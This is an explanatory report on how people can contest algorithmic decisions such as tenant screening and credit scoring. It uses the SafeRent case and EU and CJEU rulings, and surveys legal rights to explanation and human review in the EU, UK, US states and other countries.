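# Contesting algorithmic decisions: reasons, human review and correction

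## What it takes to contest an algorithmic decision

Banks, landlords, employers, insurers, public agencies and online platforms use software to make or shape decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, an apartment, a benefit, a job, a treatment or an account. Contesting such a decision means asking the decision-maker to reconsider it on the grounds that it is wrong. The decision-maker is the company or public body that makes the decision and is responsible for it, whether or not it built the software. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. Some laws give decision subjects a right to contest some decisions.

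Using that right takes six steps. The decision subject has to learn that a decision was made and that software played a part in it (notice), and why the decision went against them (reasons). They need material that could show the decision was wrong (evidence) and someone who has to deal with their objection (challenge). A person with the power to change the outcome then has to reconsider it (human review), and the decision-maker has to fix the error (correction).

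### One refusal in Massachusetts

In the spring of 2021 Mary Louis applied for an apartment in Malden, Massachusetts. Metropolitan Management Group, which ran the complex, screened applicants with the SafeRent Score, a number between 200 and 800 that SafeRent Solutions calculates from data including credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and eviction records. Louis, another tenant and a non-profit later sued both companies. Most of what follows comes from their *Amended complaint* (Louis, Douglas and Community Action Agency of Somerville, 2022), which gives only one side's account. SafeRent settled before the claims could be tested at trial.

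On May 27 a Metropolitan employee notified Louis by email that a third-party service "has denied your tenancy". She also got a limited reason, which was that her score was lower than Metropolitan's standards allowed. SafeRent disclosed the kinds of record that went into the score but not their weights or the specific sources, and it gave landlords only the final result, so Metropolitan could not have explained much more. The property manager who had shown Louis the apartment saw no reason why she should have trouble renting it, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

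She offered references from two landlords and some employers to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for at least 16 years. She also had a housing voucher, a federal subsidy that the local housing authority pays directly to the landlord. It covered about 69% of her rent, but SafeRent left vouchers out of its calculation.

Louis made her case in an email at 10:17 on the morning of July 6. Four minutes later an employee replied, "we do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening," and added that she was welcome to re-apply once she felt the screening would turn out differently. Louis had reached a person, but one who by their own account had no power to change the decision. The remaining two steps never happened. Louis took an apartment in a worse area for $200 a month more.

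Something like a correction came three and a half years later, for other people. Bedayn (2024) reported in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* that a federal judge approved a settlement in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no fault, paid over $2.2 million and agreed to leave the score off its reports in certain cases, including those of applicants with vouchers. SafeRent's lawyers had argued that the company could not be liable because landlords make the final decision, but Metropolitan's employee had told Louis that the landlord could not override the screening, so if both were right, nobody had made the decision. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, the judge in the case, Kelley (2023), allowed the claims against Metropolitan and some of those against SafeRent to proceed.

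Monica Douglas, the other tenant in the lawsuit, appealed to a different landlord over the same score. In her first letter, she explained that an eviction on her record happened because the owner had wanted the unit for a relative. That appeal failed, but the landlord accepted her after a housing advocacy group helped her draft a second one. At least one landlord could therefore depart from a SafeRent "deny", so "cannot override" probably described Metropolitan's policy more than any limit in the software.

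### Contesting, recourse and auditing

The invitation to re-apply was an offer of recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contesting, which aims at a past one. Their example of recourse is a job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her to the interview, and who can then go and find one. They define a decision as contestable when the decision subject has enough information on which to base a demand that the decision-maker revoke it.

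Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish seeking recourse from contesting a decision by what each takes for granted. Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was right on the facts and tries to change the facts, while someone who contests it starts from the possibility that it was wrong. The same reply can therefore be helpful for one purpose and useless for the other. Advice to repair her credit would have been reasonable, if slow, recourse for Louis, but it would not have addressed her claim that she was already a good tenant.

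Rather than reviewing a single decision, an audit examines how often a model errs, or whether it treats groups differently, across everyone it scores. Huang and Grote treat these as questions about whether using a model is justified at all, and point out that who bears the burden of proof depends on the question. Developers and decision-makers have to show that a model is reliable, but in a challenge to a single decision, the decision subject has to find the error, usually with the least information of anyone involved.

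Auditing a system and contesting an individual decision cannot replace each other. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a rejected applicant who learns that an audit found a disparate impact of 3% but cannot use that figure to show that her own rejection was mistaken. Conversely, a model can pass every audit with 95% accuracy and still be wrong about one person in twenty, and the audit does not identify which one.

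### Four grounds of challenge

Pursuit (2021), the University of Melbourne's research magazine, asks on what grounds anyone can object to an algorithm's decision if the algorithm follows the process its makers programmed. There are four grounds, and they differ considerably in who holds the proof.

Wrong data about the person is the easiest problem to understand. The Lever's *Artificial Intelligence Is Making the Housing Crisis Worse* describes how a senior living community in California turned away Chris Robinson, aged 75, after a screening program gave him a low score. The score reflected a littering conviction that belonged to a 33-year-old man of the same name in Texas. Robinson got the record corrected but still lost the apartment and the application fee, according to his lawsuit. A correction can simply come too late. The Markup's investigation of the industry noted that a screening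 company has 30 days to respond to a correction request, and a landlord with an empty unit may not wait that long.

A second possibility is that the data are right but the inference from them is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of cheating detection, where a school may have an accurate copy of a student's answers and wrongly conclude from it that she cheated. These errors are hard to contest because any decision-maker that works with probabilities has already accepted some mistakes. A lender that rejects everyone below a certain estimated chance of repayment knows that some of them would have repaid. To succeed, an applicant has to show that the estimate was wrong in her case, for example because equally accurate models disagree about her (predictive multiplicity), but she rarely has access to even one model.

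A person can also contest a decision because the decision-maker left out relevant facts, as Louis did in July 2021. She did not dispute her credit history, but argued that it showed little about a tenant who had a voucher and had paid her rent on time for 16 years. Metropolitan had told her in its rejection email that she could call the screening company if she believed that information on the report was incorrect. That option suited Robinson's problem but not hers, because the refusal could be mistaken even if everything on the report was accurate.

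Finally, the decision subject may say that the rule itself is unjust or unlawful. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude this ground because they want to hold decision-makers to their own principles. They reason that most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court, and that a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay has its own reason to reverse a mistaken refusal. It has no such reason to give up a policy it likes. The definition in Australia's 2019 AI ethics framework, as quoted in Pursuit, is wider. It says a person must be able to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm", which includes disputing whether to use one at all.

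The grounds can overlap. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, set final-year grades by algorithm after the pandemic had stopped exams, and students had no process for appeal. A student could argue that the algorithm had misjudged her, or that it was unjust to grade anyone partly by their school's past results. Protesters objected to the injustice, and teachers' assessments replaced the algorithmic grades for everyone. Louis wrote in her email about omitted facts, but in her lawsuit she challenged the rule itself, arguing that scoring voucher holders by credit history discriminates by race and source of income. References and a voucher letter fit in an email, but the lawsuit needed figures about whole populations, which no individual could gather from her own file. The plaintiffs supplied median credit scores from October 2021, which were 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers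 and 725 for white consumers.

### Two legal roots

The idea that people should get a hearing when an institution takes something from them is much older than software. In the United States, the right to such a hearing comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the state must give welfare recipients an evidentiary hearing before it stops their benefits. The Court required notice with reasons, a chance to present evidence and confront the evidence against them, and an impartial person to decide.

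Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require such a hearing before the government ends Social Security disability benefits. American courts still use the test it set out, which weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken deprivation under the existing procedure and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards. The test makes how often a procedure goes wrong legally relevant. But constitutional due process binds only government, so Louis could not invoke it against a private landlord and sued under housing discrimination and consumer protection law instead.

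In Europe, the right to contest an algorithmic decision comes from data protection law. France's 1978 law on computing and civil liberties barred public bodies and companies from judging a person's conduct solely by automated profiling. It also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive extended a version of the restriction across the Union but named a weaker safeguard, a chance for the person to put their point of view. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. Its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those taken without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits them because a contract needs them or the person has consented, the decision-maker must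 offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision.

*Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues that the right to contest entitles a person to argue about the substance of the decision. On this reading, contesting must add something to the other two rights, or the drafters would have had no need to name it. The right arises only where automation is lawful, so it must mean more than objecting to being judged by a machine. It must also mean more than stating disagreement, since the right to express a point of view already covers that. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) adds that people need information to argue, so they must be told how the decision came about and why it was justified. They also need an exchange with a human who controls the outcome. This is a scholar's interpretation,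 and the regulation itself describes no procedure, but the interpretation does provide a usable test, which Louis's four-minute reply would fail.

The two traditions also apply under different conditions. Due process depends on whether the government is acting and on what the person stands to lose, and it covers a clerk's error as well as a computer's. Article 22 covers private companies too, but it depends on how much of the decision was automated. Someone refused because of a score by a private company outside Europe may be protected by neither, which was roughly Louis's position.

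### Where challenges break down

Stewart sorts the ways a challenge can fail into five types. He defines failure broadly enough to include an appeal procedure that formally exists but sets impossible standards. The second column of the table matches his types to the six steps.

| Type of failure | Step that breaks | Stewart's example or description | Stewart's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Reasons | A rejection with no reason given | Duties to explain |
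| Explanation without evidence | Evidence | An applicant hears "insufficient credit history" and cannot check it | Rights to verify, compare and test |
| Evidence without a forum | Challenge | A platform removes a post, gives a timestamp and offers no appeal | Mandatory routes of appeal |
| A forum without standards | Human review | Reviewers have unlimited discretion and no criteria for success | Published standards and precedents |
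| Standards without remedies | Correction | A credit bureau admits an error and does not update the record | Mandatory remediation |

Stewart's main complaint is that law and research concentrate on opacity. A person who is told that her risk score was 0.73 has an explanation, but she still cannot check the arithmetic, compare herself with similar applicants or see what a corrected input would do. This seems right, and it usefully corrects the assumption that a challenge needs only a good enough explanation. Stewart presents his list of failures as an analytical framework and does not claim to know which is the most common. The 168 legal cases he collected cannot show this, because people whose challenges end early seldom reach a court.

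The scheme should start earlier than reasons, because some people never find out that software played a part in their refusal and so don't know to ask. Stewart also presents the stages as a pipeline in which each requires the one before, but Douglas's case is a counterexample. According to the plaintiffs, SafeRent hid how the score worked from both landlords and applicants, yet Douglas won after an advocacy group helped her draft a new appeal. Access to the decision-maker's evidence is close to essential for someone who alleges a wrong inference or a discriminatory rule. For someone who complains that the decision-maker ignored relevant facts, a forum that will read new documents can be enough, but Louis had the documents and no such forum.

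Robinson's case shows that correcting the record and changing the decision based on it are separate parts of the last step. He got the record corrected, but the decision did not change.

### How to read appeal statistics

Decision-makers and their critics both quote the overturn rate, the share of challenged decisions that reviewers change wholly or partly in the decision subject's favour, but it is easy to misread. If an agency refuses 10,000 applications in a year, 1,000 applicants appeal and reviewers overturn 800 of the refusals, the appeal rate is 10% and the overturn rate is 80%. A critic will say that the agency gets it wrong four times out of five, while the agency will say that 92% of its refusals stood.

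The figures support neither conclusion, because nobody reviewed 9,000 of the 10,000 refusals. Suppose the reviewers were right about all the others, both the 800 they reversed and the 200 they upheld. The true error rate would then be 8% if all the unreviewed refusals were correct and 98% if all of them were wrong. The appeal statistics don't show where in that range it falls.

| Share of the 9,000 unappealed refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals in total | True error rate |
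|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 8% |
| 5% | 1,250 | 12.5% |
| 20% | 2,600 | 26% |
| 50% | 5,300 | 53% |
| 100% | 9,800 | 98% |

The 9,000 people who did not appeal probably differ from the 1,000 who did. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would lower the error rate among the rest. But people who are ill, busy, badly informed or without an advocate may not appeal however strong their case is, which would raise it. The agency could estimate this rate fairly cheaply by reviewing a random sample of the unappealed refusals. If 60 of 300 sampled refusals turned out to be wrong, the overall error rate would be about 26%, with a margin of error from roughly 22% to 30%.

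The overturn rate is also a poor measure of change over time. Suppose the agency simplifies its form, so 4,000 people appeal the next year and 1,600 win. The overturn rate falls from 80% to 40%, even though twice as many people get a refusal reversed.

Measuring how often a programme makes mistakes is an old problem. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the parties argued over the disability programme's error rate, and the Supreme Court observed that the reversal rates presented ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions one counted. The Court also distrusted such figures because claimants could add new evidence at any stage.

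That reason applies widely. The example assumed that every reversal exposed a mistake, but reviewers may reverse a refusal because they have seen information that the original decision-maker had not. If 500 of the 800 successful appeals rested on new documents, only 300 reversals would show that the agency misjudged the evidence it had, and the lowest possible error rate would drop from 8% to 3%. Whether the other 500 count as errors depends on whether the agency should have asked for those documents. Reviewers also make mistakes, and one who defers too readily to the software will uphold wrong refusals. Douglas's second appeal would appear in her landlord's statistics as one refusal overturned, even though SafeRent quite possibly calculated her score exactly as it meant to.

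## Which decisions carry a right to challenge

The right to challenge a loan or job refusal made with the help of software usually depends on how much of the decision was automated, how serious the effect is and which sector the decision falls in. Laws combine these criteria differently, so when the same kind of model is used to refuse two people, only one of them may have any way to object.

### The general rule in the GDPR

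Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision only if it is solely automated and also has a legal or similarly significant effect.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or status, for example by ending a benefit or cancelling a contract. The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. The recitals, non-binding paragraphs that help explain an EU law, give two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities ask whether the decision significantly affects the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against them. A rejected mortgage application clearly meets this test, but an ordinary targeted advertisement usually does not.

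Even then, the decision-maker may automate in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Article 22 guarantees the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision only when the decision rests on a contract or consent. When a statute authorises the automated decision, that statute has to supply the safeguards. A recital mentions a right to challenge in these cases too, but someone whose tax or benefit decision rests on national law has to look in that law for the procedure. Another paragraph of Article 22 bars decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

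If a lender automates a refusal and none of the exceptions applies, the applicant can argue to the data protection authority or a court that the lender had no right to automate the decision. This complaint is in some ways stronger than a challenge to the refusal itself, because she does not have to show that the refusal was wrong.

### When a credit score is the decision

In the Massachusetts case, SafeRent and the landlord each attributed the refusal to the other. On December 7, 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar problem in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21).

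SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells lenders an estimate of how likely a person is to repay. A bank refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only informed its business partners, who made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to act against the company, so OQ sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

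The Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was serious enough because the German court had found that a bank refuses a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

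The Court was also worried that if only the bank's last step counted as the decision, the bureau would not have to give the applicant any information about the logic of the score, and the bank usually could not do so because it did not have that information. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

Under this reasoning, SafeRent's defence would have been much weaker in Europe, because a landlord who treats a low score as final draws strongly on it. The situations are close, but this is still an inference because the judgment concerns scores for the ability to meet payment commitments, and SafeRent's score covered somewhat more.

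The judgment has two limits for anyone who wants to use it. First, the Court set no threshold for "strongly". The ruling covers a bank that follows the score in nearly every case, but it may not cover one that weighs the score against income, savings and an interview, and the evidence of what a bank does is in its own files. Second, the ruling places the Article 22 duties on the credit bureau, which can recalculate a score but cannot grant a loan, so a successful challenge may improve the applicant's score without reversing the bank's refusal. The Court left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

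### How small a human part can be

SCHUFA concerned a chain of two organisations. More often, a single organisation runs the software and one of its employees signs off on the result. The question is then whether that sign-off takes the decision outside Article 22.

According to the 2018 guidelines, a decision-maker cannot avoid the rule by inventing human involvement. If an employee routinely applies whatever the system produces and has no real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human involvement counts only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The Metropolitan employee who answered Mary Louis's email would have failed this test. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement in some of Uber's driver dismissals was merely symbolic.

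The rule gives little help with the many cases between rubber-stamping a recommendation and making a real decision. Suppose a loan officer handles 1,000 recommendations in a month and departs from two of them. She may be checking nothing, or the model may be good and she may be checking carefully. The time she spends on each file, the documents she can open and what happens to her when she disagrees would all be better evidence than the number of overrides, but the applicant cannot see any of these.

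Under this test, a decision falls outside Article 22 if the organisation gives an employee a real say in it, so the person refused loses the right to have a human look at it again. This is reasonable if the employee judged the case well, but less so if she had the power to depart from the software and seldom used it, because the test depends on her part in the decision, not on whether she got it right. Several newer laws cover a wider range of decisions, probably for this reason.

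### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to recast the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The present text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission proposed instead to allow such decisions if one of the same three conditions is met.

The larger change concerned the word "necessary" in the contract exception. Under the narrow reading in the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if the decision-maker could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. The Commission wanted the exception to apply even if a human could have taken the decision. A bank could then automate its loan decisions even if it could afford loan officers to make them.

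The member states negotiate such proposals in the Council of the EU, where the country holding the presidency drafts compromises. Cyprus, which held the presidency, circulated its first compromise, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on February 20. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the draft and concluded in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the change to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have been dropped.

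The text on Article 22 came back within two months in a milder form. Several delegations had demanded one, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a presidency note of April 17. The presidency kept the prohibition with limited exemptions and the form of a right. It also kept the Commission's main point about contracts, explaining in recital 38 that a machine should not have to be the only possible decision-maker for an automated decision to count as "necessary".

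A further draft in May (Council of the EU, 2026) again gives the person "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, followed by the three exceptions and the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. It would exempt some low-risk businesses from the duty to tell customers how they use their data, but not businesses that make Article 22 decisions, so people would still get the notice they need to object to those decisions.

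Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticised the Council's approach from the opposite side to EDRi. He objected that it trims the binding articles and lengthens the recitals, which leaves more of the interpretation to regulators whose strict readings had prompted the reform. He was writing about the whole package, but his description fits recital 38. A bank has less certainty when it relies on a recital than when it relies on an article.

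The presidency followed the May wording with a fourth compromise in June, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026). On October 21 the member states agreed on their negotiating position, which the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once its members have agreed on a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until both institutions adopt a common text, Article 22 applies as the EU passed it in 2016.

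The reform would matter less to someone who has been refused credit than the debate about it suggests. The Commission's proposal left the paragraph on contesting unchanged, and the May draft restated it. Applicants would lose the argument that a lender should not have automated the decision because a person could have made it. More automated refusals would therefore be lawful, but applicants would still have a right to contest them.

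### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes uses in employment, education, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement and migration.

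This trigger is wider than the one in the GDPR, because a human can make a decision "on the basis of" an output. But Article 86 gives the person a narrower right, which is to have the organisation explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not require anyone to reconsider the decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same explanation.

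It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right today. The EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on July 24, 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the requirements for those systems, apply only from December 2, 2027. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

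The right seems to cover no systems until December 2027, when the classification rules start to apply, because no system is legally "high-risk" before then. Those rules also exempt some Annex III systems, so without them nobody can say which ones count as high-risk. The alternative reading is that the right already exists, since Annex III names the systems and lawmakers postponed other provisions but not this one. The later date is an inference from how the provisions fit together, not an official position. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in mid-2026, and its deadline for final ones is August 2027.

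The transitional rule in Article 111(2) may narrow the right further. For a system on the market before a cut-off date, the Act applies to operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Operators include deployers, the bodies that use a system, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act. An employer with an old, unchanged screening tool could therefore argue, even after December 2027, that it owes a rejected applicant no explanation under Article 86. This is also an inference. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a separate deadline of August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

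Someone refused in December 2026 can more safely rely on the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in place. A request can cite both laws without any drawback, but it should not depend on Article 86 of the AI Act.

### Rights that come with the sector

Some rights depend mainly on what the decision is about, and little or not at all on how much of it was automated. Under Article 18 of the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, for example, consumers can ask for human intervention if a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. That includes an explanation, a chance to state their view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan. Member states had to apply their national versions from November 20, 2026.

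This right spares the applicant what is hardest to prove under Article 22, that the loan officer simply approved the automated result or that the bank drew strongly on a score. It also applies against the lender, which can change the outcome. For a consumer loan within the directive's scope, it is probably now the better starting point, although mortgages come under a separate directive.

The EU also has separate rules for online platforms and platform work, in the Digital Services Act and the Platform Work Directive. In the United States, the right to challenge a decision depends even more on the sector, because no federal law gives a general right to contest automated decisions. Federal credit law entitles refused borrowers to reasons, and anyone can dispute inaccurate data in a credit or tenant report, but neither right obliges the lender or landlord to reconsider. Health insurance and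 public benefits do have formal appeals, whether a clerk or a program turned the person down.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then changed it more than the Commission has proposed to. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on February 5, 2026.

Organisations in the UK may now take significant decisions solely by automated means on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, without having to fit into one of the three exceptions. Modified versions of the old restrictions still apply to sensitive data. The safeguards now apply to all significant solely automated decisions, rather than depending on which exception the decision-maker relies on. The decision-maker must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention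 and contest it. A person refused in the UK can therefore mostly no longer argue that automation was forbidden, but their right to contest covers more decisions than the EU's does.

The Act also defines solely automated decisions in statute, which the EU left to guidelines. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, consulted on draft guidance on the new articles in spring 2026. The draft did not count rubber-stamping a decision as involvement.

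British courts may take SCHUFA into account, but it does not bind them because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU. It is therefore an open question in the UK whether a credit score can itself be the decision. An applicant could cite the reference to profiling to argue that it can, though the reference seems to be aimed more at the lender's decision than at the bureau's score.

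### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decision-making technology cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The state's privacy regulator adopted the rules, which took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses already using the technology for such decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

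They specify more precisely than European law what a human must do to keep a decision out of scope. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the technology has substantially replaced human judgment.

California's main right is to opt out of the technology before a business uses it, which is different from challenging a result. A business can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision, so people can appeal only where the business prefers that option. An employer can also drop the opt-out for hiring decisions if its tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate, in which case a rejected applicant may have neither an opt-out nor an appeal. The underlying privacy law also exempts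 much of the data that federal credit-reporting law covers, and tenant scores like the one used against Louis would probably be exempt.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, would have let people appeal adverse decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, and then replaced the law before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, starts on January 1, 2027.

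The right applies when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision, even if a human makes the final decision. After an adverse outcome, the decision-maker has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review, which the decision-maker must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". That phrase could undo much of this protection, because a company could claim that reviewing thousands of rejected applications costs too much. Neither regulators nor courts have yet had occasion to decide how much cost is unreasonable.

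As written, Colorado's trigger would have suited Louis better than any other general rule described here, because she would not have needed to prove that the landlord's employee had no real part in the decision. But as of December 2026, nobody in either state can rely on these rights yet.

### Other countries

Laws well beyond Europe have adopted the combination of "solely automated" and "serious effect", but some have changed parts of it. Quebec's private-sector privacy law doesn't require the effect to be serious. A business that makes any decision about a person exclusively by automated processing of personal data must say so, and must let the person submit observations to an employee who can review the decision. This is slightly less than a duty to review, since the business could hear the observations without reviewing the decision.

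Brazil gives people a right to have a solely automated decision reviewed, but it does not require the reviewer to be human. An earlier version of the law did, and in 2019 the president vetoed an attempt to restore the requirement. A company can therefore arguably comply by running the case through another program.

China and South Korea allow people to refuse certain automated decisions. Unlike contesting a decision, refusing it does not require the person to show a mistake, but it only helps if somebody then decides again. Under South Korean law, one possible response is a new decision with human involvement, while the Chinese provision does not specify what happens after a refusal. The South Korean right to refuse also does not apply where the organisation relies on consent, a contract or a statute. The person can then only ask for an explanation or a review.

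Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making binds government departments and gives no rights against private companies. It covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that replace the official, and its requirements are stricter for systems with a greater likely impact. Departments must tell people how they can challenge a decision, but other law provides the means to do so.

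| Law | Trigger | Reasons | Challenge | Human reviewer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated; legal or similarly significant effect | Yes, mainly through the GDPR's information and access rights | Yes, for contract and consent; otherwise the authorising law decides | Yes, in the same cases | In force since May 25, 2018; amendment under negotiation |
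| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system; legal or similarly significant effect | Yes | No | No | Generally applicable since August 2, 2026; probably unusable before December 2, 2027 (inference) |
| EU: consumer credit directive, Article 18 | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | Yes | Yes, of the assessment and the loan decision | Yes | Member states had to apply it from November 20, 2026 |
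| UK: Articles 22A–22D | No meaningful human involvement; legal or similarly significant effect | Information about the decision | Yes | Yes | In force since February 5, 2026 |
| California: privacy regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in listed sectors | Yes, on request | Only if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Yes, if it offers an appeal | Rules in force; existing users must comply by January 1, 2027 |
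| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | Yes, within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Correction and reconsideration | Yes, to the extent commercially reasonable | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Quebec: private-sector privacy law, section 12.1 | Exclusively automated; no minimum effect | Yes, on request | Observations to the business | Employee in a position to review | In force since September 22, 2023 |
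| Brazil: data protection law, Article 20 | Solely automated; affects the person's interests | Criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets | Review on request | Not required | In force since September 2020 |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | Fully automated; refusal requires a significant effect on rights or duties | Yes, on request | Refusal in some cases; otherwise review | One possible response to a refusal | In force since March 15, 2024 |
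| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Automated decision with a major effect on rights and interests | Yes, on request | Refusal of a solely automated decision | Not specified | In force since November 1, 2021 |
| Canada: federal directive | System makes or supports a federal administrative decision | Yes, in more detail at higher impact levels | Department must explain existing routes | None specified for challenges; a human takes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | In effect since April 1, 2019 |

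## The reasons people are owed and the reasons they get

The only reason Mary Louis got when a landlord turned her down was that her score was below the landlord's standard. In Europe she could probably have demanded a fuller explanation, largely because an Austrian woman spent years asking why she had been refused a phone contract.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

A woman known in the case as CK wanted to take out or extend a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit bureau, had found her creditworthiness too low. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 27, 2025), the EU Court of Justice recounts how she tried to get an explanation.

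CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people a right of access to data about themselves. The bureau had already sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it owed her nothing more. On October 23, 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the bureau, because CK could not tell from what she had been sent how the bureau had forecast her behaviour.

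The ruling was final and enforceable, but it got CK nothing. The bureau sent no further information, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, rejected her application on the grounds that the bureau had already done enough. She then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the bureau had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

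- the personal data that the bureau had used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the bureau had given her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

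The Vienna judges had good reason to want a way to check the bureau's explanation. The bureau told CK that her credit standing was very good, yet the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The bureau may have explained a score that the operator never used. The judges asked the Court of Justice how much a company has to disclose for the information to be "meaningful", whether the person must be able to verify it, and what happens if the company invokes trade secrets or other people's privacy. The Court answered more than five years after CK won her case against the bureau.

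### Why a formula is not enough

The CJEU held that someone in CK's position can require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The words "actually applied" matter most because a company can accurately describe how its scoring works in general without explaining her result.

The Court also held that a company does not meet its duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It reasoned that people need the information to express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly unless they understand the reasons. A company cannot excuse itself by saying that its model is too complicated to explain.

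The Court suggested that an operator could answer adequately by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. To see why this can help, suppose that a scoring model, much simpler than any bureau would use, starts every applicant at 600 points, adds 5 for each year at her current address and subtracts 50 for each unpaid bill on file. The operator requires 620. An applicant with four years at her address and one unpaid bill scores 570.

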